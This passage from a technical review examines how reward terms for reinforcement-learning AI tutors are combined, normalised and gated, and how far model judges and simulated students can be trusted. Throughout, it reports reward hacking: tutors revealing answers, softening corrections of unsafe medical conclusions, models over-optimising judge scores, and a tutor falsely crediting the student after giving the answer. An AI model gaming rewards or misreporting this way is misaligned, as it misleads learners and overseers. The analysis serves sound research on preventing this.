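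Like the next-reply score of Scarlatos and colleagues, this comparison looks only one message ahead. Ambati and colleagues tried letting the student reply once before the attempts, but two thirds of the comparisons then ended in ties, and the resulting tutors did much worse. The score also counts an answer the student gives to the tutored problem while he can see the tutor's latest message. It would therefore reward the tutor for stating the answer, although the tutor's instructions forbid this. In a separate check, stating the answer raised the student's immediate accuracy to 82.5%, compared with 7.5% without the answer, but did not change the record of what he knew. A reward based on changes in that record would therefore give the tutor no credit for stating the answer. On 300 new problems, students whose record had changed after relevant help solved 67.7%, compared with 5.0% before the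 help.

### Three findings from one dialogue

A tutor may adapt well without changing what the student can do. Chen and colleagues evaluate the tutor's adaptation and the learner's reasoning separately in a benchmark of 354 teaching tasks, 100 of which are conversations with a simulated learner. One evaluation scores each tutor message in its immediate context. Another assesses whether, over the whole dialogue, the tutor changes strategy after new evidence, increases help and then reduces it, and checks understanding at the end. A third credits the learner only for reasoning that the tutor has not just supplied.

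In one of the conversations, an anxious statistics student has to find the chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects 1% of people. The test detects 99% of cases but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. She answers 99%. Of 10,000 people, 99 would be true positives and 495 false positives, so the right answer is 99/594, or one in six.

The evaluation of single messages credits the tutor for reassuring the learner and having her count the positives in a group of 100 people. She works out 0.167. The tutor then correctly explains that most positive results are false, but this message gets a lower rating because she could have drawn that conclusion herself. The dialogue as a whole moves sensibly from reassurance to counting to checking, but it never gives her a problem in a different setting. She does solve the same problem again with the disease affecting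 50% of people and explains that she had ignored how rare it was, which counts as a change in the learner. A check of the final answer would have recorded one success, but not this change or the differences in quality between the tutor's messages.

The benchmark also tests whether models can choose a good teaching action when they receive all the evidence at once. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between scores on this test and scores for tutoring in conversation was 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, ranked 15th at choosing the action and 2nd at tutoring. Most of the tutoring scores lie between 0.72 and 0.77, so small errors can change the ranks, but there is no reason in these figures to expect that rewarding good single decisions will produce good conversations. For 15 of the models, the hardest learner was one who cooperates but asks for shortcuts and confirmation, and a tutor that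 adapts to what this student wants will do his work for him.

### When the benefit comes after the dialogue

Training can also remove good teaching whose benefit comes too late to be rewarded. In EDUARDO, the share of the tutor's moves that asked the student to work independently fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues call this move support fading and explain that it helps the student over several problems, while their training dialogue covers only one. The test after the dialogue gives the student a new problem to solve alone, whether or not the tutor has prepared the student to do so. In addition, practice only adds text to the student model's notes, whereas it might strengthen a person's skill.

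Extending an episode to include a later equation without help may not be enough to favour a tutor that withdraws its help, if the reward still counts success with help. In an invented example, a tutor can guide a student through three practice equations, or guide him through the first and let him do the other two alone (fading). With guidance he solves each equation with probability 0.9, and alone he solves the second with probability 0.5 and the third with 0.6. On a fourth equation, without help, his probability of success is 0.4 after constant guidance and 0.7 after fading. If the reward counts only the practice equations solved, constant guidance has the higher expected reward, 2.7 against 2.0. Rewarding only the fourth equation favours fading. Rewarding all four equally still favours constant guidance, by 3.1 to 2.7, and the fourth would need more than about 2.3 times the weight of each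 practice equation to reverse this.

A reward over several problems also needs a simulated student whose skills carry over from one problem to the next. AdaTutor keeps its record of the student's skills for only one conversation, and the next problem starts from the original profile. Keeping the record would be a simple extension, but it would also have to change with time and independent practice. Forgetting over time would give the tutor a reason to review old material. If the student learns only from the tutor's explanations, the tutor still gets no reward for fading (gradually withdrawing help).

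The longer the episode, the harder it is to tell which message helped. A short test between problems could provide intermediate scores. The developer would choose the questions, give them to the student without the tutor's messages, and reward the signed change in the score, so that the tutor gains nothing extra by confusing the student and then correcting him. The student should not get practice from the test, which is easy to arrange by testing a copy of a simulated student. The order of the problems has to be fixed or rewarded separately, since otherwise the tutor could choose problems that make its teaching look good. An episode of ten problems also takes about ten times as many messages for each final score.

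With human students, the intermediate tests come from ordinary schoolwork. For example, the British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* looked at success in the next study unit. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high-school deployment in which Chung and colleagues combined a language-model tutor with reinforcement learning that chose the next exercise. Students did better on an unaided final exam than those who received the exercises in a fixed order. Choosing exercises involves far fewer decisions to credit for the result than choosing every message of a conversation.

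## Combining reward terms that compete

A dialogue can score well on one measure and badly on another. A tutor may get the student from 3x = 6 to x = 4 without reacting to anything he wrote, or react sensibly to every reply but run out of turns before he reaches the answer. Training needs one advantage per dialogue, so a developer who rewards both correctness and adaptivity must decide how much of one can make up for a lack of the other. This trade-off depends largely on whether the software normalises the scores before or after adding them.

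### Adding before or after normalising

Suppose the software samples four dialogues on the same problem. Correctness is 1 if the student passes the test afterwards and 0 if not, and a judge rates adaptivity from 0 to 1.

| Dialogue | Correctness | Adaptivity | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Average of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.90 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1.09 | +1 |
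| C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.09 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.90 | 0 |

If the software adds the scores and normalises the sum, correctness determines the sign of every advantage, and adaptivity shifts the advantage by only 0.2. The two scores have equal weight in the sum, but correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and adaptivity one of 0.05, so correctness counts ten times as much. Multiplying adaptivity by ten would compensate for this, but the spread changes from group to group, and in a group where adaptivity ran from 0.2 to 0.9, the same factor would make adaptivity far outweigh correctness.

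The last column shows the average after normalising each score within the group. The correctness scores become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the adaptivity scores become −1, +1, −1 and +1. Both now have the same influence, whatever their original spread.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed GDPO as a general replacement for GRPO when there are several rewards. GDPO normalises each reward within its group, adds the results, and normalises the total again across the dialogues in the batch. The last step keeps the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards, and some runs without it failed to converge.

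They also point out that normalising a sum discards information. Suppose two dialogues are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the second dialogue earns neither. Normalising the sum gives the same advantages whether the first dialogue earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantages twice as large when it earns both.

Ties are harder to fix. Suppose three dialogues score 1, 1 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0 and 1 for adaptivity. Every sum is 1, so the group gives GRPO no training signal. Normalising each reward separately breaks the tie only if the rewards have unequal weights. Separate normalisation gives each reward non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites and cancel when added with equal weight. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give these numbers as a case in which it preserves the difference.

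### The price of equal influence

Dialogues A and D both get an advantage of 0. The student passed in A and failed in D, but D's adaptivity rating is 0.1 higher, which fully offsets the failure. If the judge's ratings vary by 0.1 when it rates the same dialogue twice, D's lead may be due to chance. Because the ratings are divided by their spread, ratings of 0.60 and 0.61 would have given the same advantages.

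*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives this effect for a single reward. The minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. If the spread is ten times smaller, the variance is a hundred times smaller and the minimum noise is a hundred times higher, other things being equal. Separate normalisation applies the same division to every reward, so a nearly constant reward can make the update very noisy.

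Most implementations add a small constant, ε, to the standard deviation before dividing. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this constant as stabilizing a nearly constant reward. It works if the reward is exactly constant, since every advantage is then zero. But a typical ε of about one millionth has almost no effect when the spread is 0.005. To suppress noise, ε has to be about as large as the noise. With ε = 0.05, ratings with a spread of 0.005 would give advantages of only ±0.09, while correctness would still give ±0.91.

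A developer can also weight the rewards after normalising them. If correctness has three times the weight of adaptivity, the four dialogues get +0.5, +1, −1 and −0.5. Adaptivity still affects the score, but every successful dialogue scores higher than every failed one.

Experiments outside tutoring have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Normalising each reward separately, rather than normalising their sum, raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they normalised the sum without dividing by its standard deviation, none of the test outputs had the right format. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model trained with separate normalisation kept its best accuracy, while one trained on a normalised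 sum peaked early and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to the reward with the larger variance dominating the sum.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts. With five rewards, normalising each one separately diluted the correctness signal, and no variant beat a single gated reward. But one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so these logs are weak evidence against the method.

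The results are compatible if a small spread in a reward sometimes reflects real differences between dialogues and sometimes mostly noise. A developer can check which it is by having the judge rate the same dialogues twice. If two ratings of the same dialogue differ about as much as ratings of different dialogues, that reward should not get as much influence as the others.

### When the easy reward wins

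Weights can also fail when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and their own method, the smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

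They had more success with a gate, paying the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Length reward | Normalisation | Correct answers | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For every short answer | Sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For every short answer | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if correct | Sum | 53.3% | 29.2% |
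| Only if correct | Separate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both trained models solved fewer problems than the untrained one. With the gate and separate normalisation, the model solved slightly more, with far fewer overlong answers. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the differences in accuracy could be chance, but the change in length is too large to be chance. On some of the other collections, GRPO was as accurate or slightly more accurate.

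A tutoring model can learn to send short, friendly messages long before it learns to find out why a student wrote 3x = 6. If the reward function gives points for brevity and tone in every dialogue, the model can earn them even if it teaches the student nothing.

A gate also changes the effect of separate normalisation. Suppose adaptivity counts only if the student passes, so the four dialogues score 0.6, 0.7, 0 and 0 for it. Normalising adaptivity and correctness separately and then averaging them now gives +0.92, +1.07, −1.00 and −1.00. Dialogues A and B differ by only 0.15 instead of 1, because most of the spread in the adaptivity score now comes from whether the student passed, which the correctness score already measures. Normalising adaptivity only among the dialogues that passed can avoid this, and gives averages of 0, +1, −0.5 and −0.5.

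The reward should be gated on a requirement if no other success can make up for failing it. If the reward is gated on the student's result and the student fails in all four dialogues, the tutor learns nothing from how well it adapted. EDUARDO instead rewards the student's result only if the tutor told the truth and did not hand over the solution.

### PEARL's eight dimensions

*PEARL* combines more teaching criteria than the other tutors described so far. A judge model reads each finished dialogue, together with the problem, the reference solution and the simulated student's profile, and scores eight dimensions:

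| Dimension | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct explanations, calculations and feedback |
| Leakage control | No premature answer, key calculation or decisive step |
| Completeness | All necessary steps, mistakes addressed, a proper conclusion |
| Cognitive load | Concise, clear and relevant messages |
| Socratic guidance | Questions that keep the student the main problem solver |
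| Metacognition | The student finds mistakes and explains or checks the reasoning; the tutor sums up the method |
| Adaptivity | A new strategy when the student is stuck, and questions of suitable difficulty |
| Emotional support | An encouraging tone, with mistakes treated as chances to learn |

The leakage criteria allow direct explanation after the student has tried enough, stays stuck or asks for it. A tutor is therefore not penalized for telling a student what 3x means, but it can exploit the criteria if a simulated student asks for explanations too readily.

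The researchers first train the tutor, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate dialogues in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was the tutor. They then use reinforcement learning on groups of eight dialogues that share a problem and a simulated student. The judge is a version of Qwen3-32B that they trained on 803,000 examples scored by Gemini 3 Pro.

The completion gate applies first, setting every criterion in every dimension to zero if the judge finds that the tutoring stopped too early. A tutor therefore earns no points for a kind and adaptive conversation that leaves the student at 3x = 6. Accuracy has no such gate, so a dialogue that contains a false statement can still score higher overall than others in its group if it does better on the other seven dimensions.

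The software then averages the criteria within each dimension and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Scores of 0.62 and 0.78 both become 0.7, so small differences in the judge's ratings usually disappear before normalisation can enlarge them. Rounding therefore makes amplified noise less frequent, but it doesn't make the noise smaller when it occurs. Scores of 0.59 and 0.61, for example, become 0.5 and 0.7, and normalisation can enlarge that difference like any other.

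Long dialogues lose a little. Each level has a lower boundary, which is 0.6 for a score of 0.7. If *r* is the rounded score, ℓ its lower boundary, *N* the number of turns and *N*_min the number in the group's shortest completed dialogue, the penalised score is

$$\tilde r = \ell + (r - \ell)\,0.98^{\,N - N_{\min}}$$

The penalty can never reach 0.1 because every level lies 0.1 above its boundary, so a long dialogue at level 0.7 always scores higher than a short one at 0.5. Finally, the software normalises each dimension within the group, as Liu and colleagues do, and averages the eight advantages.

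### What each part added

The researchers added the parts one at a time and had PEARL's own reward model score the resulting tutors out of 100. "Rounds" is the average length of a dialogue.

| Version | Leakage control | Guidance | Metacognition | Adaptivity | Average of all eight | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.8 | 79.1 | 50.0 | 81.2 | 79.6 | 5.3 |
| After imitation | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
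| With reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| With separate normalisation | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| With rounding | 84.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
| With the turn penalty | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 7.1 points, and more than half of that gain came from metacognition. Dialogues also became about two and a half times as long, at 16.7 rounds with a limit of 20. The tutor may have learnt to ask for one more explanation or to check whatever the student had just written, which would explain both the metacognition gain and the longer dialogues. The higher average hid a slight decline in leakage control, one of the things it was meant to protect.

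Normalising each score separately raised leakage control by 10.6 points, more than it raised any other dimension. This is the best evidence in tutoring that averaging raw scores can neglect a dimension. Rounding added about a point to the average. Each version has only one result, so the smaller gains may be noise.

The turn penalty cut dialogues from 15.0 to 6.9 rounds. Guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6 and adaptivity from 93.9 to 90.7, but accuracy rose from 88.4 to 94.0 and leakage control from 84.7 to 89.3. Shorter dialogues could explain both gains even if the tutor's individual messages did not improve, because half as many messages leave fewer chances for a mistake or a leak.

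### How a small penalty became a large one

This effect is surprisingly large for a penalty that stays below 0.1. The penalty for eight extra turns is only 0.015, since 0.98⁸ is about 0.85. The normalisation probably explains this. When all eight dialogues have the same rounded score in a dimension, only the turn penalty differs between them, and dividing by the spread turns 0.015 into a full-sized advantage.

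Imagine that four of the eight dialogues take 7 turns and the other four take 15. The long ones have better guidance, at level 0.9 against 0.7, and all eight tie on everything else. On guidance, the long dialogues get +1 and the short ones −1. On each of the other seven dimensions, the long ones get −1 for their length and the short ones +1. The averages are

$$\text{long: } \frac{1 - 7}{8} = -0.75 \qquad\qquad \text{short: } \frac{-1 + 7}{8} = +0.75$$

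The update therefore favours the dialogues with worse guidance, although the formula preserves the order of quality within each dimension. The length penalty becomes stronger as the tutor improves, because scores tie more often. A developer could avoid this by treating length as a ninth reward with its own weight, so that the penalty counts once instead of in every tied dimension.

### Judges that did not train the tutor

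The researchers scored the dialogues with their own reward model and with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experienced teachers also compared pairs of dialogues without knowing which tutor had written them. The last column shows the share of comparisons that the trained tutor won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Tutor | PEARL's reward model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Teachers' preference for PEARL over this tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
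| PEARL | 92.9 | 84.2 | |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6 | 69.1 | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.8 | 85.7 | 42.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.9 | 90.4 | 41.2% |
| MuduoLLM-14B | 59.2 | 52.7 | 79.5% |
| InnoSpark-plus-72B | 51.9 | 47.1 | 83.3% |

On all three measures, training improved the tutor, and the trained tutor beat MuduoLLM and InnoSpark, two open models built for education. PEARL's reward model, whose preferences matched teachers' on 82% of 300 other pairs, scored PEARL's tutor above GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and the teachers rated GPT-5.1 higher. The teachers chose GPT-5.1's dialogue in 52% of comparisons and the trained tutor's in 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is not fully independent either, since it is related to Gemini-3-Flash and to the Gemini model that supplied the ratings used to train the reward model.

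The separate scores may explain why the teachers disagreed with the reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated GPT-5.1 far lower on leakage control (51.6 against 76.5) but higher on guidance (85.5 against 77.3) and adaptivity (90.0 against 73.5). The developer chose equal weights, but teachers may care more about guidance and adaptivity, which the turn penalty reduced most. The ablation would be more useful if teachers had also compared the tutors trained with and without that penalty.

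### Friendliness and safety

Emotional support is one of eight dimensions in PEARL. In medical teaching, a reward for a pleasant tone had a dangerous result. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to lead a group of medical students through a patient's case by asking questions. They used simulated students and patients, and started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images such as X-rays.

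In early experiments, He and colleagues used general rewards for educational quality. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor revealed it too soon. When it emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and softened or avoided corrections, even when a student drew a dangerous medical conclusion. They describe both behaviours but do not report how often either occurred.

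The new reward scores each tutor response on three axes. The structure axis covers the required format, a sound summary of the discussion, and whether the response ends in an open question to the group. The analysis axis covers the tutor's private notes on each student and on the group as a whole. The safety axis covers medical facts and the patient's safety. The reward is normally the sum of these scores, but a negative score for facts, safety or the required format triggers a veto, which replaces the sum with −15. Revealing the diagnosis doesn't trigger a veto and lowers only the structure score.

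A veto of −15 is less severe for the offending response than it looks, and harder on the others. Suppose that in a group of eight, four responses score 6, three score 4 and one receives the veto. If the software divides by the group's spread, as standard GRPO does, this example gives:

| Veto penalty | Advantage of the vetoed response | Of a response scoring 6 | Of a response scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
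| −5 | −2.55 | +0.61 | +0.04 |
| −15 | −2.62 | +0.50 | +0.20 |

Tripling the penalty barely changes how strongly training discourages the unsafe response, but it halves the difference in training signal between better and worse teaching among the safe ones. While vetoes are common, the tutor mostly learns to avoid them. He et al. report that vetoes occurred in 8% to 12% of responses early in training and below 2% later. At 10%, more than half of all groups of eight responses would contain at least one veto, and at 2% about one in seven would. The tutor would therefore learn the finer points of teaching mainly later in training.

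To test the design, they removed one part of the reward at a time and had GPT-4.1 rate the tutors from 1 to 10 on unseen cases. The figures are averages of three runs:

| Version | Teaching strategy | Managing the group | Medical accuracy and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.26 |
| Without the structure axis | 7.95 | 8.32 | 8.20 |
| Without the analysis axis | 8.12 | 7.45 | 8.22 |
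| Without the safety axis | 8.28 | 8.38 | 7.55 |
| Without the veto | 8.30 | 8.39 | 6.92 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 7.58 | 7.83 | 7.65 |

Removing an axis mainly lowers the rating closest to it, which is a good reason to keep the axes separate. The version without the veto still received points for accuracy and safety, but only as part of a sum, and its safety rating fell below that of the tutor without any reinforcement learning. Apparently, gains elsewhere in the sum had offset unsafe statements during training. Removing the safety axis did less damage, which makes sense only if that version kept the veto.

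With the full reward, the tutor averaged 8.35, compared with 6.96 for the untrained model, 7.42 for TutorRL and 8.36 for GPT-4o. TutorRL was built to teach mathematics to one student, so it is a weak baseline here. Three medical educators who rated 100 dialogues gave the tutor an average of 8.73 and OpenAI's o3 an average of 8.41. In another study, 200 medical students rated the tutor 8.61 and o3 8.42, although they found o3 more pleasant to interact with (8.55 against 8.25). These ratings reflect people's opinions of the tutor, not how much they learnt.

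Another experiment bears directly on softened corrections. In 300 cases, He and colleagues instructed one of four simulated students to make a factual error, settle on a diagnosis too early or propose something unsafe. The tutor succeeded if that student admitted the error and corrected it in the next turn. Its success rate was 88.5%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o, and 88.6% in cases involving a safety or ethical risk. A tutor would have failed this test by politely agreeing with the student, but might have passed by simply announcing the diagnosis. The result is therefore better evidence that the veto fixed the excessive friendliness than that the new reward stopped the tutor from revealing answers.

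### Rewards, shortcuts and restraints

Each shortcut needs a restraint from a reward that the shortcut itself does not raise:

| Reward term | Behaviour it is meant to produce | Shortcut it invites | Term that restrains the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate on the tutored problem | The student reaches the answer | Stating the answer | Disclosure penalty or gate |
| Disclosure penalty or gate | The student does the reasoning | Questions that give no help | Solve rate or learning gain |
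| Gain on a new problem, with the tutor's messages hidden | The student can use the method alone | Dictating a rule for the student to repeat | Gate against dictated text |
| Score for predicting the student's answers | An accurate diagnosis | Asking questions with obvious answers | Test questions that the tutor does not choose |
| Chance of a correct next reply | Hints that the student can use | Leading the student through fragments | Credit for the work left to the student |
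| Rise in estimated mastery | Progress at each turn | Confusing the student, then correcting the confusion | An equal deduction for every fall |
| Adaptivity rating | A new strategy after new evidence | Switching strategy regardless of the student | Learning gain on a new problem |
| Metacognition rating | The student explains and checks the reasoning | Routine requests for reflection that prolong the dialogue | Turn penalty |
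| Turn penalty | No wasted turns | Rushing, with less guidance | Completion gate, guidance and adaptivity ratings |
| Completion gate | Tutoring that reaches a proper end | Finishing the work for the student | Disclosure penalty or gate |
| Friendliness or emotional support | Encouragement after mistakes | Softening or skipping corrections | Correctness gate or safety veto |
| Safety veto | Dangerous errors never pass | Correcting by announcing the answer | Credit for an open question |

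## How far judges and simulated students can be trusted

Most of the restraints in this table depend on a judge model's verdicts, and most of the learning they protect is a simulated student's. If the judge mistakes a revealed answer for a hint, or the simulated student corrects its errors regardless of what the tutor does, a tutor can earn a high reward without teaching well. Developers can test both by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of teachers and the simulated student's answers with those of real students.

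### How often judges agree with teachers

*PEARL* reports a test of model judges against experienced teachers. The researchers drew 300 pairs of dialogues at random, each pair on the same problem and with the same kind of simulated student. Two experienced teachers independently chose the better dialogue in each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each model preferred the same dialogue as the teachers. "Close" pairs are those that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given similar scores.

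| Judge | All pairs | Clear pairs | Medium pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's reward model | 82.0% | 94.3% | 76.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.0% | 89.4% | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 73.0% | 89.4% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.7% | 59.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| MathTutorBench scoring model | 50.7% | 50.4% | 54.9% | 45.3% |
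| InnoSpark reward model | 46.0% | 50.4% | 45.1% | 40.0% |

Training Qwen3-32B on Gemini's ratings to create PEARL's reward model raised its agreement with teachers from 54.7% to 82.0%. Guessing would produce about 50%. The reward model's lead over GPT-5.1 is less certain. It agreed with teachers on 246 pairs and GPT-5.1 on 235, a difference that chance could produce, and on the close pairs it led by only one.

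The close pairs matter most for training, because training compares several dialogues by the same tutor about the same problem. If the judge is right about 69% of such comparisons, the other 31% push the tutor in the wrong direction. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of dialogues and only slow the training down. But consistent mistakes teach the tutor the wrong behavior. For example, if the judge always prefers the dialogue with more questions, the tutor learns to ask more questions, even when they don't help the student.

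The teachers' verdicts are also the only part of this test that does not come from Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the ratings that trained PEARL's reward model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified pairs as clear or unclear. On other dialogues, the reward model matched Gemini 3 Pro's ratings 88% of the time on average, but this measures only its agreement with Gemini.

### One message or a whole dialogue

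The MathTutorBench scoring model did no better than guessing, yet several of the studies above rely on it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used its teaching scores to compare their penalties, and the teaching scores on which UCO beat TutorRL also came from it. Macina and colleagues use it as their main measure because it is independent of both the judge used to train EDUARDO and the judge used to evaluate EDUARDO.

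The two tests measure different things. The model scores one tutor message at a time, given the conversation so far. PEARL's teachers compared complete dialogues, so they could notice that the tutor's fifth question repeated its third, or that a series of individually good hints produced no progress. The model can miss such faults even if it judges each message well.

A relevant but imprecise measure should do better on the clear pairs, where the difference between two dialogues is large. The general-purpose models do, but the MathTutorBench model stays at 50.4%, so its scores for whole dialogues have no visible relation to what these teachers preferred. Whether it is useful for single messages remains open. Teachers would need to compare single messages to test that fairly.

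Rating full dialogues and comparing single messages can give very different results, as they did for EDUARDO's 14B tutor. Training cut the tutor's disclosure rate by two thirds and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of its teaching in full dialogues from 1.24 to 3.17 out of 5. But when the tutor wrote single messages in the middle of a human dialogue, the share that beat the human teacher's rose by only one percentage point, to 71%. The single-message test therefore missed one of the largest changes in the study, probably because the human teacher had already set the pace, while in its own dialogue the model can explain everything in its first message. About a quarter of the untrained model's dialogues broke off early, which lowers its full-dialogue rating but cannot explain its higher disclosure rate.

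EDUARDO's win rates are therefore evidence that it writes good next messages, but not that it conducts good lessons. The averages for TutorRL and UCO are less trustworthy because they summarise whole dialogues. Even without these averages, it is clear that a tutor that discloses 89.5% of solutions teaches badly. But UCO's lead over the TutorRL tutor with λ = 0.75 (4.6 against 3.9) is weak evidence that UCO teaches better.

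### The same model at 29% and at 93%

Studies disagree even more about disclosure than about teaching quality, although disclosure seems easier to judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues published disclosure rates for TutorRL and its untrained base model in 2025. Macina and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, measured both models' rates again in 2026.

| Tutor | 2025 study | 2026 study |
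|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 29.3% | 93% |
| TutorRL | 5.4% to 25.1% under the soft penalty | 83% |

The 2026 paper does not specify which penalty its copy of TutorRL was trained with. A difference in penalty could explain part of the gap in the second row, but not the gap in the first, where the rate rose by 64 points for the same untrained model. The student model is also the same in both studies, and the 494 test problems appear to be nearly all of the 500 from 2025. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two studies ran and judged the dialogues.

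The judge was Gemma3-27B in 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Changing the judge alone can change scores a lot. With the same criteria, PEARL's reward model gave GPT-5.1 a score of 84.9 out of 100 for leakage control, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 51.6.

The rules changed too. The 2025 prompt mainly forbids complete solutions, whereas the 2026 rules also forbid a single premature mention of the answer or the key method, even inside a question. Macina and colleagues print these rules for the judge they used in training. If Gemini applied the same ones in the evaluation, the algebra example would come out like this:

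| Tutor's message about 5x − 3 − 2x = 9 | 2025 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution, as an opening message | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| "What do you get if you add 3 to both sides?", before any attempt | Probably allowed | Disclosure |
| The same question, after the student writes 3x = 6 | Allowed | Allowed |
| "So could x be 4?", late in the dialogue, before the student has found it | Probably allowed | Disclosure |

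The case in the second row is more common in 2026 because of how dialogues begin. In 2025 either side could open, and a student who opened presented an attempt. In 2026 the student always opens, with "initial thoughts or questions". Under the tutor's instructions, "how do I do this?" is not an attempt, so a tutor that replies with the method breaks the rule at once. Dialogues can also run to 21 messages instead of 16, which creates more chances for a disclosure.

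The change in the tutor's instructions should have had the opposite effect. The 2025 instructions prohibited revealing the answer. The 2026 instructions also prohibited naming the method too early and required the tutor to let the student choose the next step. But TutorRL was trained with the shorter instructions, and a model of this size may not follow the longer ones well.

All four figures would fit if the 2025 judge caught only obvious disclosures, which may have occurred in about 29 of every 100 dialogues by the untrained model, and missed subtler ones in another 64. Training against similar rules would then have removed many of the obvious disclosures and left most of the subtle ones. This is a guess, because the two judges scored different dialogues. But the fall from 93% to 83% is too large to be chance, so the penalty probably did reduce disclosure as measured by the stricter judge,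 though not nearly to 5%.

With little effort, researchers could have both judges score the same stored dialogues under both sets of rules, which would separate the effect of the judge model from that of the rules' wording. Without this check, a disclosure rate can be used to rank tutors within a study but is weak evidence of how often a tutor would give answers away in a school.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

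So far the judge's score has only been a measurement. Once it becomes the reward, training pushes the tutor toward whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose that four questions per dialogue are ideal and that teaching gets worse with fewer or more. The judge recognises this but also adds 0.08 for every question, needed or not. With invented numbers:

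| Questions per dialogue | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

As a tutor goes from asking one question to asking four, both the judge's score and the teaching improve. From four to six, the score keeps rising while the teaching gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. The judge's bias towards more questions was the same throughout, but it did no harm while extra questions also helped the student. A judge can therefore pass a test on ordinary dialogues and still reward worse teaching later in training.

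Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, observed this outside tutoring. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A judge of the same size compared each prediction with the person's actual reply and scored it for similar meaning and complete information, up to a total of 2. The researchers chose these two criteria because a stronger judge's scores on them correlated at more than 0.5 with human ratings. They left out intention and style, for which the correlation was only about 0.35.

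During training, the judge's score for the model's replies rose to about 1.4, or 1.8 if the model reasoned before replying. But the mean log-probability the model assigned to the real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Human raters preferred the model's reply to the real one in 36.5% of comparisons before training, and in none after training against the judge.

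The trained model wrote very long replies, repeated earlier turns, confirmed details that nobody had questioned and asked unnecessary questions. Some replies listed several possible answers in brackets. These habits would be harder to notice in a tutor, because a pointless clarifying question looks like Socratic teaching and repeating the student's words looks like attentive listening.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, followed a similar failure for longer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without checking its answers. Instead, the model was given its own solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward increased with the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the true answers. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward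 kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Accuracy also peaked and then began to fall with some separate judges with fixed weights, so self-evaluation was not the only cause. A tutor could exploit the same tendency to agree by ending every dialogue with "You've now worked this out yourself", as one of the TutorRL tutors did after supplying the answer.

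### Several judges, outside judges and better rules

Accuracy collapsed in the same way when Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four evaluators from different model families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), although the reward became smoother. Using several judges is meant to catch tricks that would fool only one of them.

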